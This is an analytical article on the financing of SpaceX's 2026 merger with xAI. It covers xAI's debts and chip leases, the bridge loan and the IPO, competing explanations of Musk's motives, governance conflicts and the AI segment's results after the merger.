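The merger valued xAI at $250 billion, with no markup on the Series E share price. Sacra gives the valuation in that round as $230 billion, which probably excludes the $20 billion of new money. The round raised more than its target, so xAI was not short of willing investors when it merged.

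### Loans and leased chips

xAI and X had also borrowed heavily. At the end of 2025 they owed $17.5 billion on five loans and notes, all of which credit markets treated as junk, meaning debt with a substantial risk of default.

| Debt | Principal, $ million | Interest rate | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| X floating-rate term loan | 6,504 | Benchmark plus 6.5 points | October 2029 |
| X fixed-rate term loan | 5,966 | 9.5% | October 2029 |
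| xAI fixed-rate term loan | 995 | 12.5% | June 2030 |
| xAI floating-rate term loan | 995 | Benchmark plus 7.25 points | June 2030 |
| xAI secured notes | 3,000 | 12.5% | June 2030 |

The benchmark is SOFR, a rate based on the cost of borrowing overnight against US government bonds. Lenders add a margin to it according to how risky they think the borrower is.

X's two loans made up 71% of the total and were unrelated to AI. They stem from Musk's purchase of Twitter, which left a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley holding $13 billion of debt. The banks sold the debt in early 2025, according to Outlook Business' *SpaceX Sells $25 Bn Bonds to Refinance Elon Musk's X, xAI Debt*. xAI took on the loans when it bought X that March, and borrowed another $5 billion for itself in June.

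Before the merger, SpaceX could borrow far more cheaply than xAI. In February 2025 it arranged a $1.5 billion credit line, which it did not draw on that year, at 0.75 to 1.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate SOFR. Four months later, xAI's floating-rate loan carried a rate 7.25 points above SOFR, even though the lenders had first claim on xAI's assets. If SpaceX took over xAI's debts, the combined company could save this difference of at least six points.

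xAI also raised money by leasing chips. A fund run by Valor Equity Partners sets up a special purpose vehicle, which buys the chips with money from Valor's investors and from lenders. xAI rents them for five years, and the rent repays the lenders. If xAI stops paying, the lenders can take the chips but not xAI's other assets, Verdict reports. The contract is a triple net lease, so xAI also pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes.

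Apollo (2026) announced in January that its funds had led a $3.5 billion financing for the first such vehicle, which was buying $5.4 billion of equipment. A second deal of the same size followed in February, and a third lease in April committed SpaceX to pay $6.6 billion over five years.

SpaceX's accounts list this rented equipment as the company's own property and the future rent as debt. Accountants call this a failed sale-leaseback, in which a company sells equipment and rents it back on terms that amount to a loan. The first two deals had added about $9 billion to SpaceX's debt by the end of March 2026. The AI segment's cash shortfall excludes $2.7 billion of equipment that SpaceX acquired in the first quarter and that its financing partners paid for directly.

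### How long $20 billion would have lasted

How long $20 billion would have lasted xAI from January 2026 depends mainly on its rate of spending. At $1 billion a month, the figure reported in the press, it would have lasted 20 months. At the AI segment's average shortfall in 2025, about $1.16 billion a month, it would have lasted 17 months. At the segment's average shortfall in the first quarter of 2026, $2.78 billion a month, it would have run out in just over seven months, around August 2026.

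Assuming that xAI started with $20 billion is a simplification. It had already received $13.5 billion from Series E by the end of 2025 and may have spent some of it, but it also had money from other sources. A rough estimate puts its cash at the end of the year at roughly $17 billion. xAI had $4 billion left in January 2025, and during the year it raised $19.9 billion from share sales and about $9.4 billion from net borrowing. The AI segment's shortfall used $14.0 billion, and interest and smaller payments used about $2 billion.

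That is plausible, since SpaceX, xAI and X together held $24.7 billion. The rest of Series E then brought in $5.9 billion, bringing xAI's total to about $23 billion, enough for eight months at its early 2026 burn rate. Tesla's $2 billion and the second chip lease would have added two or three months. So the seven-month runway estimate is a little short.

A more serious objection is that two of the three months in that quarter came after the merger. xAI may have spent faster because it had SpaceX behind it, which would make the short runway a result of the merger rather than a reason for it. The accounts suggest that at least some of the spending was committed before the merger. At the end of 2025, the group had $7.1 billion of unpaid equipment bills, almost as much as the AI segment's entire capital expenditure in the next quarter.

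Contracts required xAI and SpaceX's other businesses together to spend only $2.7 billion more in 2026. xAI could have slowed its expansion once it had paid for what it had already received. In January, it had a runway of about eight months to a year if it kept expanding at the same pace, and much longer if it slowed down.

### The $20 billion bridge loan

On March 2, 2026, a month after the merger, Bloomberg's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* reported that X and xAI would repay all of this debt, but its sources did not say where the money was coming from. The most likely source was the $20 billion that xAI had just raised. Repaying the five debts cost $18.9 billion with interest and penalties, which would have used nearly all of that money.

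The money came from SpaceX, which had taken out a $20 billion bridge loan. Reuters made the loan public on April 23 in *Exclusive-SpaceX refinanced debt with stopgap $20 billion loan before IPO filing* (2026). Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley arranged it, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk’s debt costs*. It was due in September 2027, with an option to extend to March 2028.

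The loan was unsecured, so the lenders had no claim on specific assets if SpaceX defaulted. Its interest rate was still only 0.75 to 1.75 percentage points above SOFR, depending on SpaceX's credit rating, while xAI had paid 7.25 points above SOFR with its assets pledged. SpaceX reports an effective rate of 4.58%, including fees, at the end of March 2026.

Replacing xAI's $3 billion of 12.5% notes with the bridge loan at 4.58% cut annual interest on that sum from $375 million to about $137 million, a saving of $238 million a year. But SpaceX also paid a $518 million penalty for repaying the notes early, which would take more than two years of savings to recover, longer than the bridge loan could last. The penalty was far more than the 6.25% premium in the notes' terms, or $188 million, probably because it also compensated the noteholders for interest they would have earned until mid-2027.

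The Next Web estimates that the bridge loan roughly halved the annual interest on all five debts, to about $900 million. The early repayment penalties came to $1.16 billion, so SpaceX needed more than a year of interest savings to recover them. Saving about $900 million a year would cover only ten days of the AI segment's shortfall at the early 2026 rate, so the cheaper debt, though useful, could not have made much difference to xAI's runway.

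The loan itself also provided little new money, since about $1.1 billion of the $20 billion remained after the repayments. The refinancing removed the old lenders' claims on xAI's and X's assets before the share sale. It also solved a legal problem created by the acquisition. SpaceX had broken the terms of its own $1.5 billion credit line when it acquired xAI, because its new subsidiaries owed too much. This technical default did no practical harm because SpaceX had drawn nothing on the line, and the banks waived it a month later. A buyer with more time would normally have obtained the waiver first, so the default is slight evidence that SpaceX was in a hurry.

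The loan barred SpaceX from selling Starlink's assets outside the group, which stopped it from separating its most profitable business from its debts. The loan also limited net debt to 3.75 times annual EBITDA, or about $22.4 billion based on adjusted EBITDA of $6.0 billion in the year to March 2026. SpaceX had $29.1 billion of debt and could subtract 85% of its $15.9 billion of cash, leaving net debt of about $15.7 billion.

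That left room for about $7 billion more, or about $16 billion if the chip leases do not count as debt under the agreement. Net debt rises when a company borrows and also when it spends its cash. The whole company was burning $9 billion a quarter, so it would have reached the limit in less than half a year either way. The agreement's definitions may have allowed somewhat more, but SpaceX still could not have kept paying for xAI with loans of this kind and had to sell shares, earn more or spend less.

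### The share listing and the notes that followed

At the end of March 2026, the combined company had $23.7 billion in cash and short-term securities. At that quarter's burn rate, this would have lasted less than eight months, about as long as xAI's own money would have lasted without a merger. The merger had therefore done little by itself to extend xAI's runway.

SpaceX's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on June 12 at $135 each, according to *SpaceX Announces $25B Inaugural Notes Issue* (Pusey, 2026). The main offering raised $75 billion. Axios puts the total at $86 billion, probably because the banks used the customary option to sell 15% more shares. A week later SpaceX had $100.8 billion in cash, enough for almost three years at the early 2026 rate of cash burn.

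SpaceX had raised a little over $9 billion of equity to build its rockets and Starlink. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* puts the figure at more than $10 billion of venture funding. xAI had sold about $40 billion of preferred shares in less than three years. The listing raised around nine times the equity that had gone into rockets and Starlink. SpaceX will not spend all of the new money on AI, but its older businesses had never needed money on that scale.

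SpaceX had six months to repay the bridge loan from the listing's proceeds. Instead, on June 23, SpaceX (2026) announced $25 billion of notes whose proceeds would repay the loan in full, leaving the money from the shares for other uses. The notes fall due between 2031 and 2056 and pay 5.35% to 6.65% interest, with an average of about 5.9%. That is more than the bridge loan's rate but about half the rate on xAI's old notes. At the new rate, SpaceX should save roughly $870 million in interest by June 2030, when the old notes would have fallen due, which exceeds its $518 million penalty for repaying them early.

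SpaceX's three investment-grade ratings were all in the BBB tier, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX bankers prepare for bond sale of at least US$20 billion* (2026). BBB is the lowest investment-grade tier, but many pension funds and insurers that avoid junk debt can buy BBB notes. XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6% after earnings* reports that SpaceX's debt and finance leases had reached $39.3 billion by the end of June, up from $22.9 billion at the end of 2025.

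In October SpaceX was negotiating a further $40 billion to pay for Nvidia chips, according to reports summarized in EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). Lenders were expected to receive 7.75% on the chip-backed debt and 8.3% on its lowest-rated portion. On November 19 SpaceX set out to sell up to $32 billion of bonds as part of a larger chip financing, according to FinanzNachrichten's *SpaceX verschafft sich neue Liquidität* (2026). The cost of leased chips had been lower in February, so the merger had not given xAI permanently cheap financing.

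### Who gained and who took on the risk

xAI's lenders gained immediately. They got their money back years early, with $1.16 billion in penalties on top. The lenders who had paid for its chips did well too. Apollo had bought $3.5 billion of the first vehicle's debt in December 2025 at about 99 cents on the dollar, and after the merger it traded as high as 106 cents. With a second purchase in February, Apollo's paper gains came to around $250 million, according to Private Equity Wire's *Apollo makes $250m in unrealised gains from xAI*, which cites Bloomberg.

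SpaceX paid $2.9 billion to xAI shareholders, mainly staff, who chose cash over shares. This was more than Tesla's investment brought in, so the merger initially reduced the group's cash. Those who took shares did better, at least at first. At the listing price, each former xAI share was worth about $97, 28% above the Series E price and eight times what Series B investors had paid.

Valor gained as an investor in both SpaceX and xAI, and as manager of the vehicles that leased chips to xAI. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX discloses the leases as related-party transactions, and they cost it $186 million in interest in the first quarter of 2026. This conflict of interest is another reason not to assume that every price in these deals was negotiated at arm's length, though the terms may still have been fair.

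xAI's borrowing became cheaper because SpaceX's existing shareholders took on much of the risk. Before the merger, SpaceX could lose at most the roughly $2.6 billion it had invested in xAI. Afterward, it owed the bridge loan and guaranteed at least one of the chip leases, so Starlink's earnings and SpaceX's rockets now backed debts that only xAI and X had owed.

Public investors then took on a share of the funding, supplying $86 billion in SpaceX's listing. They got little say in how SpaceX would spend it, because Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. In August, after the shares had lost much of their early gain, Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026) quoted Cory Johnson, a strategist at Epistrophy Capital Research, as saying the listing was about "hopes and dreams and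 not the nuts and bolts of the business".

Noteholders are better protected than shareholders because SpaceX has to pay them first. According to Outlook Business, Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management said SpaceX's credit depends largely on Starlink's growth and on whether the AI business can support itself before the available equity runs out.

### What might have happened without the merger

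xAI's financing improved after the merger, but some of the improvement would have come anyway. SpaceX estimated that at the end of 2025 the $3 billion of xAI notes were already worth $3.17 billion. At that price a buyer would earn about 11% a year by holding them until 2030, so lenders were already asking for less than the original 12.5%. The first vehicle's chip debt, sold that December, paid about 10%. Lenders were also keen on AI projects in general. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Axios counted $165 billion of debt for data centers, chips and the largest cloud companies by mid-June 2026, which was already $27 billion more than in all of 2025.

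Apollo's two purchases of chip debt give a cleaner comparison. Both were for $3.5 billion, supported $5.4 billion of equipment and involved a five-year lease to the same company. The debt sold in December 2025 paid about 10% interest, while the debt sold in February 2026 paid 7.375%, a difference of about $92 million a year. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* attributes the February debt's investment-grade rating to a guarantee from SpaceX. SpaceX's backing most likely explains most of the difference in interest, though some of it may reflect changes in the market or in the equipment.

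SpaceX could have provided that backing without a merger by guaranteeing xAI's leases for a fee, lending it money or buying more of its shares, as it had in 2025. Such deals between two companies under Musk's control would have raised their own legal questions, and SpaceX's shareholders would have wanted something in return. But they were still possible, so the fact that the merger made borrowing cheaper does not prove that Musk merged the companies for that reason.

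The listing is harder to judge because there is no way to observe how much SpaceX would have raised without xAI. SpaceX might have gone public anyway, since banks estimated before the merger that it could raise more than $50 billion. It could then have invested some of the proceeds in xAI as an outside shareholder. The listing raised about $36 billion more than that estimate, but the banks had described $50 billion as a minimum, and share prices can change a lot in five months.

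The size of the listing is more revealing than the listing itself. Musk had long resisted taking SpaceX public, according to Morningstar, and the company's older businesses roughly covered their own costs in 2025. They could have used some extra money for Starship, or for the $8.5 billion in cash SpaceX had promised for EchoStar's spectrum. But they seem unlikely to have needed $86 billion unless SpaceX was already planning to build data centers in orbit on its own.

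## What Musk, investors and analysts said the merger was for

Musk said he merged the companies to put data centers in orbit. In a memo on SpaceX's website, which The Space Review quotes, he estimated that within two to three years "the lowest cost way to generate AI compute will be in space". SpaceX would launch the data centers, and xAI would use them.

SpaceX filed plans for a million satellites of this kind, Semafor reports, about a hundred times the 9,600 it had in orbit in March 2026. The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite networks in the United States, was reviewing the application when the companies merged, according to TechInformed. According to Telecompetitor's summary, the memo also described a later stage in which SpaceX would add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year at 100 kilowatts per ton of satellite, which would require launching a million tons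 a year. SpaceX launched 2,213 metric tons in 2025. If all of that had been AI satellites, they would have supplied about 0.22 gigawatts, less than a quarter of what xAI's chips on the ground could draw by March 2026.

None of the passages these outlets quote mentions xAI's spending. Think Yet Again's *AI & SpaceX 2* (2026), a blog post, quotes one about money the satellites would earn. Musk wrote that orbital data centers "will fund and enable self-growing bases on the Moon" and a civilization on Mars. Semafor's own commentary similarly argued that his companies have always been about reaching Mars. A memo celebrating a merger is an unlikely place to admit a shortage of cash, so the omission is weak evidence that there was no shortage.

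### Data centers in orbit

The argument for putting data centers in orbit is partly about money. Musk believes space would help overcome the huge cost of the electricity and other resources that AI needs on Earth, according to Fortune (2026). Three days after the announcement, he told podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, that solar panels are five times as effective in orbit. Fortune (2026) reports that he expected space to become the most economical place for AI in 30 to 36 months. Data centers on Earth can also wait three to five years for a grid connection, according to Sacra's *SpaceX building orbital data centers*, although xAI avoided much of that delay in Memphis by generating its own power.

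Most of the objections concern Starship. Mogensen wrote in *Scientific American* that the rocket's ability to launch satellites was largely unproven, that its development was behind schedule, and that SpaceX had not made clear what form the satellites would take. SpaceX was more cautious in its June prospectus than Musk had been in February. It told investors that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling", and that several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, had led to mishap investigations.

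Cooling is another difficulty, because space has no air or water to carry heat away from the chips. The satellites would need large radiators, which Sacra counts among the heavy parts that Starship would have to lift cheaply. But SpaceX lists cooling on its website among the constraints on Earth that its planned AI1 satellites would avoid. Both points can be true, since the satellites would need radiators but no cooling water.

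These are reasons to doubt the schedule, but Musk could still have merged the companies because he believed in orbital data centers, even if the plan later failed.

The schedule matters more for the question of motive, because even on Musk's timetable, cheap computing in orbit would have come too late to reduce the bills xAI was about to face. His estimate of two to three years meant between February 2028 and February 2029, and SpaceX expects to launch its first AI satellites in 2028 at the earliest. At the start of 2026, xAI had enough cash for about eight months to a year if it kept expanding at the same pace. Until cheap computing in orbit arrived, it would have to keep buying chips for use on the ground.

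SpaceX did not need to own xAI to launch data centers for it, since it already launches satellites for companies that compete with Starlink. Ownership would still help with a project this large, because a satellite maker and an AI developer would each be at risk if the other changed its plans. Musk's control of both companies reduced that risk, but while they had different shareholders, every contract between them could raise the question of which group was subsidizing the other.

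Orbital data centers would also need a great deal of capital before they earned anything. SpaceX would still have to pay for expensive chips, as well as solar panels, radiators and launches. xAI could not have paid for such a project alone, so someone who fully accepts Musk's explanation can still conclude that xAI needed SpaceX's money.

### Who called the merger a rescue

The most direct statement came from an unnamed xAI investor quoted in the *Financial Times*, who said, according to Semafor, "There wasn't a choice, he couldn't leave xAI alone." The investor cited competition, saying that Google and OpenAI dominated among consumers and Anthropic among businesses, and that xAI on its own was "not that good". A weak competitive position makes it harder to raise money later, but it doesn't mean the company is running out of cash now.

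xAI had shared its results with investors, so this person may well have known its finances. There is no indication that the investor took part in Musk's decision, so the remark about his having no choice is an inference by a well-informed outsider. The investor also stood to gain from the merger and called it a win for both companies, though a bigger one for xAI's shareholders. Someone in that position has little reason to belittle xAI, which makes the criticism more credible.

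Bloomberg called the merger a "lifeline" and pointed to xAI's debts, its well-funded rivals and the regulatory scrutiny that followed Grok's sexualized images. It added that xAI and X brought in little revenue compared with SpaceX, and that much of that revenue came from Musk's other businesses. The prospectus gives only limited support for the second claim. Tesla paid X about $4 million for advertising in 2025 and accounted for $2 million of xAI's revenue, out of $3.2 billion for the whole AI segment. Bloomberg may have been counting payments from SpaceX, which the combined accounts leave out, or treating X as a customer of xAI.

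Axios wrote that the deal "salvaged a money-losing operation in the name of a far-off vision". This was the outlet's own judgment, and its article quotes no insider who called the deal a rescue. According to Semafor, The Information's co-executive editor said that Musk, like the leaders of other AI startups, found it very hard to compete with rich technology companies. Gülen's article used "instant bailout" in its headline and credited the phrase to analysts.

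These commentators were mostly interpreting the same debts and leaked figures. Their agreement shows that the merger was easy to read as a rescue, but it adds little evidence about what Musk intended.

Some investors repeated Musk's explanation instead. DFJ Growth's *xAI joins SpaceX to Accelerate Humanity’s Future* presents orbital data centers as the long-term way to meet AI's demand for energy. DFJ Growth is a venture capital firm that had invested in SpaceX, and its co-founder Randy Glein joined SpaceX's board in the month of the merger, after 17 years as an observer. The firm therefore had good access to the company and a strong interest in supporting the official account. It also points out that xAI had announced a $20 billion fundraising only a month earlier, which counts against any claim that xAI was about to collapse.

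The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about liability insurance for company directors and officers, reports that two companies were set up in Nevada on January 21 to carry out the merger. xAI had announced its $20 billion fundraising 15 days earlier. Either Musk was considering a merger while investors were still buying xAI's shares, or he decided on it very quickly afterward. Either way, xAI had plenty of cash when he was preparing the deal, so any financial pressure came from what it planned to spend next.

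Musk was best placed to know his reasons, but he also had the strongest interest in how people understood them. SpaceX was preparing to sell shares, and buyers would probably pay more for a company building data centers in space than for one rescuing an AI developer. The prospectus is stronger evidence than the memo because a company can face legal claims if it misleads investors. It describes how SpaceX's rockets and satellites could support xAI's work, which is consistent with the memo, but it does not explain why the merger happened in February 2026 or what alternatives SpaceX considered.

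### Other possible motives

Several other explanations for the merger would make sense even if xAI had started 2026 with enough cash for five years. Each could be an alternative to the need for money or an additional motive.

The merger changed what SpaceX was selling to investors, making it "also an AI infrastructure play" (The Next Web, 2026). Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that the deal shifted SpaceX's valuation from that of a rocket company to that of "a critical infrastructure plus platform business". If investors were willing to pay more for AI companies, Musk could have wanted xAI inside SpaceX before the listing regardless of how much cash xAI had.

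Michael Sobel, president of the investment firm Scenic Management, said investors would have been "super stoked" about a "clean" SpaceX listing but were more hesitant about a combination of companies, according to Axios.

A rough comparison based on the listing price gives no sign that owning xAI made investors value the rockets and Starlink more highly. At $135 a share, SpaceX's 13.1 billion shares were worth about $1.77 trillion, or $1.69 trillion without the $75 billion that the new shareholders had just paid in. Before the merger, banks had suggested a valuation of more than $1.5 trillion for SpaceX alone. The difference, about $190 billion, is less than the $250 billion at which the merger valued xAI. However, the banks' estimate was only a minimum, and share prices in general may have changed in the meantime. Musk may also have expected a larger effect than he got.

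Forecasts the banks made before February 2, with and without xAI, would be much better evidence. If they showed that xAI would raise the listing price by more than its own value, the story would have been a sufficient motive. If they showed a smaller increase, Musk must have had another reason to include xAI.

xAI's owners included people who had backed Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 and had held shares in a private company ever since. Berg (2026) reported in *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* that SpaceX was already planning to go public when it bought xAI. The merger therefore gave these investors the prospect of selling their shares on a stock exchange once the usual restrictions on early sales expired.

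xAI could have listed its own shares instead, but buyers would then have had to judge it without Starlink's profits. The AI segment's operating loss in 2025 was $6.4 billion, twice its revenue. This motive fits the *Financial Times* investor's view that xAI's shareholders gained most. It would be more convincing if messages from before the merger showed them pressing Musk for a way to sell. The recent fundraising points the other way, because it attracted more money than xAI had sought from investors who were willing to hold shares in a private company.

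**Shared engineering.** SpaceX had practical uses for xAI's models. By April it was using Grok to help manage the Starlink network, according to The Next Web. *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* (Hong, 2026) reported that Musk told SpaceX's employees in August that they would be Grok's "parents" because xAI's models would train on company data.

On the day of the merger announcement, xAI told its staff that they could not use SpaceX's internal sites or work directly with its employees without approval, because of rules on sharing defense and space technology. SpaceX's workers might be allowed to use some of xAI's tools, according to Briefly's *xAI shares Q&A with staff on what they can expect*, which summarizes a press report. Those rules would have applied whatever Musk's motive was, but they suggest that joint engineering would not produce quick results.

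Musk's companies can also work together without merging. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, and Tesla is a partner in SpaceX's planned chip factory. Engineering would be a stronger explanation for the merger if SpaceX and xAI had tried to run a joint project by contract and failed. Without such evidence, the engineering benefits might make a merger useful, but they don't explain why it was necessary.

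Musk already held most of the votes in both companies, so he did not need a merger to gain control of xAI. But SpaceX's two main share classes let it raise $75 billion in its public listing while he kept control. The class it sold to the public carries one vote per share, and the class that Musk mostly owns carries ten. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing and expected to hold 82.4% afterward.

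Semafor notes that Musk had complained about having too little say at Tesla, so control probably mattered to him. That helps explain why he preferred a merger to a large outside investor, but the merger was valuable to xAI only because xAI needed so much capital.

The other motives are also connected to xAI's finances, to different degrees. A more attractive listing would bring in money that SpaceX could spend on chips. Tradable shares would reward existing investors and could make new ones more willing to fund Musk's next project. Summaries of the deal in the style of *The Batch* often combine these reasons, and *xAI Blasts Off* lists better financing, a closer focus on space, and orbital data centers in a single sentence. Shared engineering is the motive least connected to xAI's finances and the one with the weakest evidence from the time of the merger.

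The best evidence for distinguishing these motives is probably in the documents SpaceX's directors saw before they approved the deal. A forecast of when xAI would run short of money, or a comparison between buying xAI and lending to it, would support the financial explanation. A plan for orbital data centers with a budget, a schedule and a reason a contract would not work would support Musk's explanation.

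### SolarCity and X as precedents

Axios compared the merger with Tesla's purchase of the indebted solar company SolarCity in 2016. Musk was the chairman and largest shareholder of both companies. He presented the purchase as part of a plan for "solving the sustainable energy problem". Axios notes that solar power is now a minor part of Tesla's business, although Musk still promotes it as an answer to AI's need for energy.

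Tesla shareholders sued, arguing that SolarCity was failing and that Musk had made Tesla rescue it and pay too much. The Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Musk in 2022, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023. The trial judge found that SolarCity was short of cash but still solvent and valuable. He criticized Musk for being too involved in the negotiations, but concluded that Tesla had paid a fair price.

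The case shows that a merger can relieve a company's cash shortage and still be fair to the buyer's shareholders. The same could be true of xAI's merger, so evidence that the company needed money would not prove that SpaceX overpaid.

SolarCity, however, needed cash immediately, while xAI had just raised more than it had asked for. Tesla was also publicly traded, and its outside shareholders voted on the deal, whereas SpaceX had no public share price in February 2026. SolarCity is therefore a good precedent for Musk's willingness to combine a struggling company with a stronger one, but the court's finding on price does not apply to xAI.

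xAI's purchase of X in March 2025 is closer in form. Musk controlled both companies, neither was listed, and they exchanged shares at values that outsiders could not check. Semafor called the $33 billion price for X "hand-wavy".

When xAI bought X in 2025, the finances were almost the reverse of those in the 2026 merger. xAI, the buyer, was spending far more than it earned, but investors were eager to buy its shares. X was making money before interest, taxes and depreciation, but it owed about $12.5 billion. The 2025 deal was therefore not a precedent for a profitable parent taking on an expensive AI developer.

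The loans from Musk's purchase of Twitter passed to xAI when it merged with X in 2025, and then to SpaceX when it merged with xAI in 2026. Each merger moved the debts to a company that investors were more willing to fund. This supports the view that financing was one of Musk's considerations, although debts follow a company in any merger of this type, whatever its purpose.

### A price with Musk on both sides

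When unrelated companies merge, the buyer and seller bargain over the price. Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, so their merger lacked that check. His interest in the exchange ratio depended on whether he owned a larger share of SpaceX or of xAI. The other shareholders had to rely on the directors to protect them.

A listed company would normally handle such a conflict by appointing a committee of independent directors, hiring outside advisers and holding a shareholder vote. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine, cited in The D&O Diary, added that someone would probably "own the shares, dislike the merger, and sue". The D&O Diary argues that because both companies were private, Musk could in effect set their relative values, complete the deal and then tell the investors.

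Whatever Musk's reason for wanting a merger, it was easier to complete before SpaceX's listing than after it, so the timing alone does not show that xAI was running out of time.

According to Berg, Gibson Dunn & Crutcher represented SpaceX and Sullivan & Cromwell represented xAI. Having separate lawyers provided some safeguard, but lawyers act on their clients' instructions, and Musk controlled both clients. The section of SpaceX's prospectus on dealings with insiders lists payments as small as $100,000 for office space, but it does not explain how the companies arrived at the exchange ratio or state whether a committee of independent directors approved it.

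SpaceX considers five of its eight directors at the time of the listing independent under stock exchange rules. Several of them have long-standing ties to Musk. Luke Nosek co-founded PayPal with him, Ira Ehrenpreis sits on Tesla's board, and Steve Jurvetson sat on it for 11 years. Antonio Gracias, whom SpaceX does not count as independent, was a director of both Tesla and SolarCity when they merged. The D&O Diary notes that courts increasingly look at such personal and financial ties as well as formal titles. These ties do not prove that the directors failed to question the price, but they make it harder to assume that anyone bargained against Musk.

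State law also affects how closely a court would examine the deal. Delaware courts often require a controlling shareholder with a conflict of interest to show that the process and price were fair. SpaceX is a Texas company, and the companies set up for the merger were in Nevada. Nevada law presumes that directors acted properly and generally holds them liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. According to The D&O Diary, using Nevada companies could make a challenge harder if important approvals took place through them.

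SpaceX added further barriers to shareholder lawsuits when it went public. Shareholders must now hold 3% of the company's shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price, to sue on its behalf. Claims go to a specialized Texas business court or, if that court cannot take them, to arbitration. They are decided without a jury, and shareholders cannot bring a class action unless SpaceX agrees.

Tesla shareholders sued over Musk's role in xAI, among other matters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*. They filed the suits in 2024, two years before the merger, so the cases cannot settle whether SpaceX paid a fair price. In April 2026 a Delaware judge dismissed three of the suits because Tesla's shareholders had voted to have such cases heard in Texas, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before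 Texas Move* (2026). The shareholders appealed in May, according to Price's *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move* (2026).

SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, challenged SpaceX's account of the merger more directly. In June it complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the prospectus left out important facts about xAI. Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and Musk had written in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC argued that SpaceX should have considered whether xAI's assets had lost value, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

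SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had already criticized the company's governance. Its accounting argument is also limited, because SpaceX never recorded the $250 billion price as an asset it could write down. But the departures and Musk's remark support the *Financial Times* investor's doubts about xAI's strength as a business, and raise the question of whether $250 billion was a reasonable price only weeks earlier.

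A lawsuit over the merger could force SpaceX to disclose what its directors knew about xAI's finances and which alternatives they considered. The SolarCity trial produced internal emails and testimony from Musk. The 3% rule makes a similar case much harder to bring against SpaceX.

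## Spending and revenue since the merger

SpaceX spent $32.3 billion on equipment for its AI segment between April and September 2026, the first two full quarters after the merger. That was two and a half times what the segment had spent in all of 2025. The segment's quarterly revenue grew from $0.8 billion at the start of the year to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, mainly because SpaceX began renting chips to other AI developers on a large scale.

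The table's second-quarter figures come from the results SpaceX (2026) published in August. The third-quarter revenue and capital expenditure come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), which summarizes the company's filing. The ranges are estimates.

| AI segment, $ billion, 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
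| Advertising revenue | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Other revenue, including computing and Grok | 0.48 | 2.19 | 7.02 |
| Operating profit or loss | −2.47 | −1.26 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −0.61 | 1.15 | 2.6 to 5.2 |
| Capital expenditure | 7.72 | 15.83 | 16.44 |
| Cash shortfall | 8.33 | 14.68 | 11.2 to 13.8 |
| Cash shortfall per month | 2.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 to 4.6 |

The estimate of the AI segment's third-quarter operating profit starts from SpaceX's total operating income, which was $2.79 billion according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Connectivity earned $2.37 billion of that, which leaves about $0.42 billion for the Space and AI segments together. The Space segment had revenue of $1.77 billion, and its costs in the second quarter were $1.5 billion. If its third-quarter costs were between $1.5 billion and $2 billion, the AI segment made an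 operating profit of roughly $0.2 billion to $0.7 billion.

A comparison with the previous year points to the lower end of that range. The AI segment's revenue was $6.7 billion higher than in the third quarter of 2025 and its costs were $4.6 billion higher, so its operating result improved by about $2.1 billion. The segment lost about $3.9 billion in the second half of 2025. If half of that loss fell in the third quarter, the segment made an operating profit of about $0.2 billion in the same quarter a year later.

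Adjusted EBITDA is harder to estimate because it leaves out depreciation and share-based pay. Those two costs came to $2.4 billion in the second quarter and probably rose in the third, as SpaceX installed more chips. The estimate in the table is based on an assumed total of between $2.4 billion and $4.5 billion.

Even at the favorable end of these estimates, the AI segment was using $3.7 billion more cash each month than it brought in, despite its operating profit. The company's net profit of $4.4 billion is also a poor guide to the health of the business, because it exceeded operating income by $1.6 billion. At least that much came from items such as taxes, interest or gains on investments.

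The AI segment's second-quarter shortfall of $4.9 billion a month was nearly five times the burn rate that newspapers had reported before the merger. The $4.9 billion figure may be slightly too low, because the three segments together had a shortfall of $14.8 billion for the quarter, while Peers, in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*, puts the company's actual cash burn at $16 billion. If the AI segment caused the entire difference, its shortfall was about $5.3 billion a month.

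SpaceX's older businesses again roughly offset each other in the second quarter, when Starlink's segment had a surplus of $1.2 billion and the Space segment had a shortfall of $1.4 billion. Starlink's surplus was 63% larger than in the first quarter, but it would have covered only about a twelfth of the AI segment's shortfall.

### Renting chips to competitors

SpaceX earns its AI revenue mainly by renting data center capacity to companies such as Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic and Google develop models that compete with Grok. The story describes the business as closer to a cloud provider's than an AI laboratory's.

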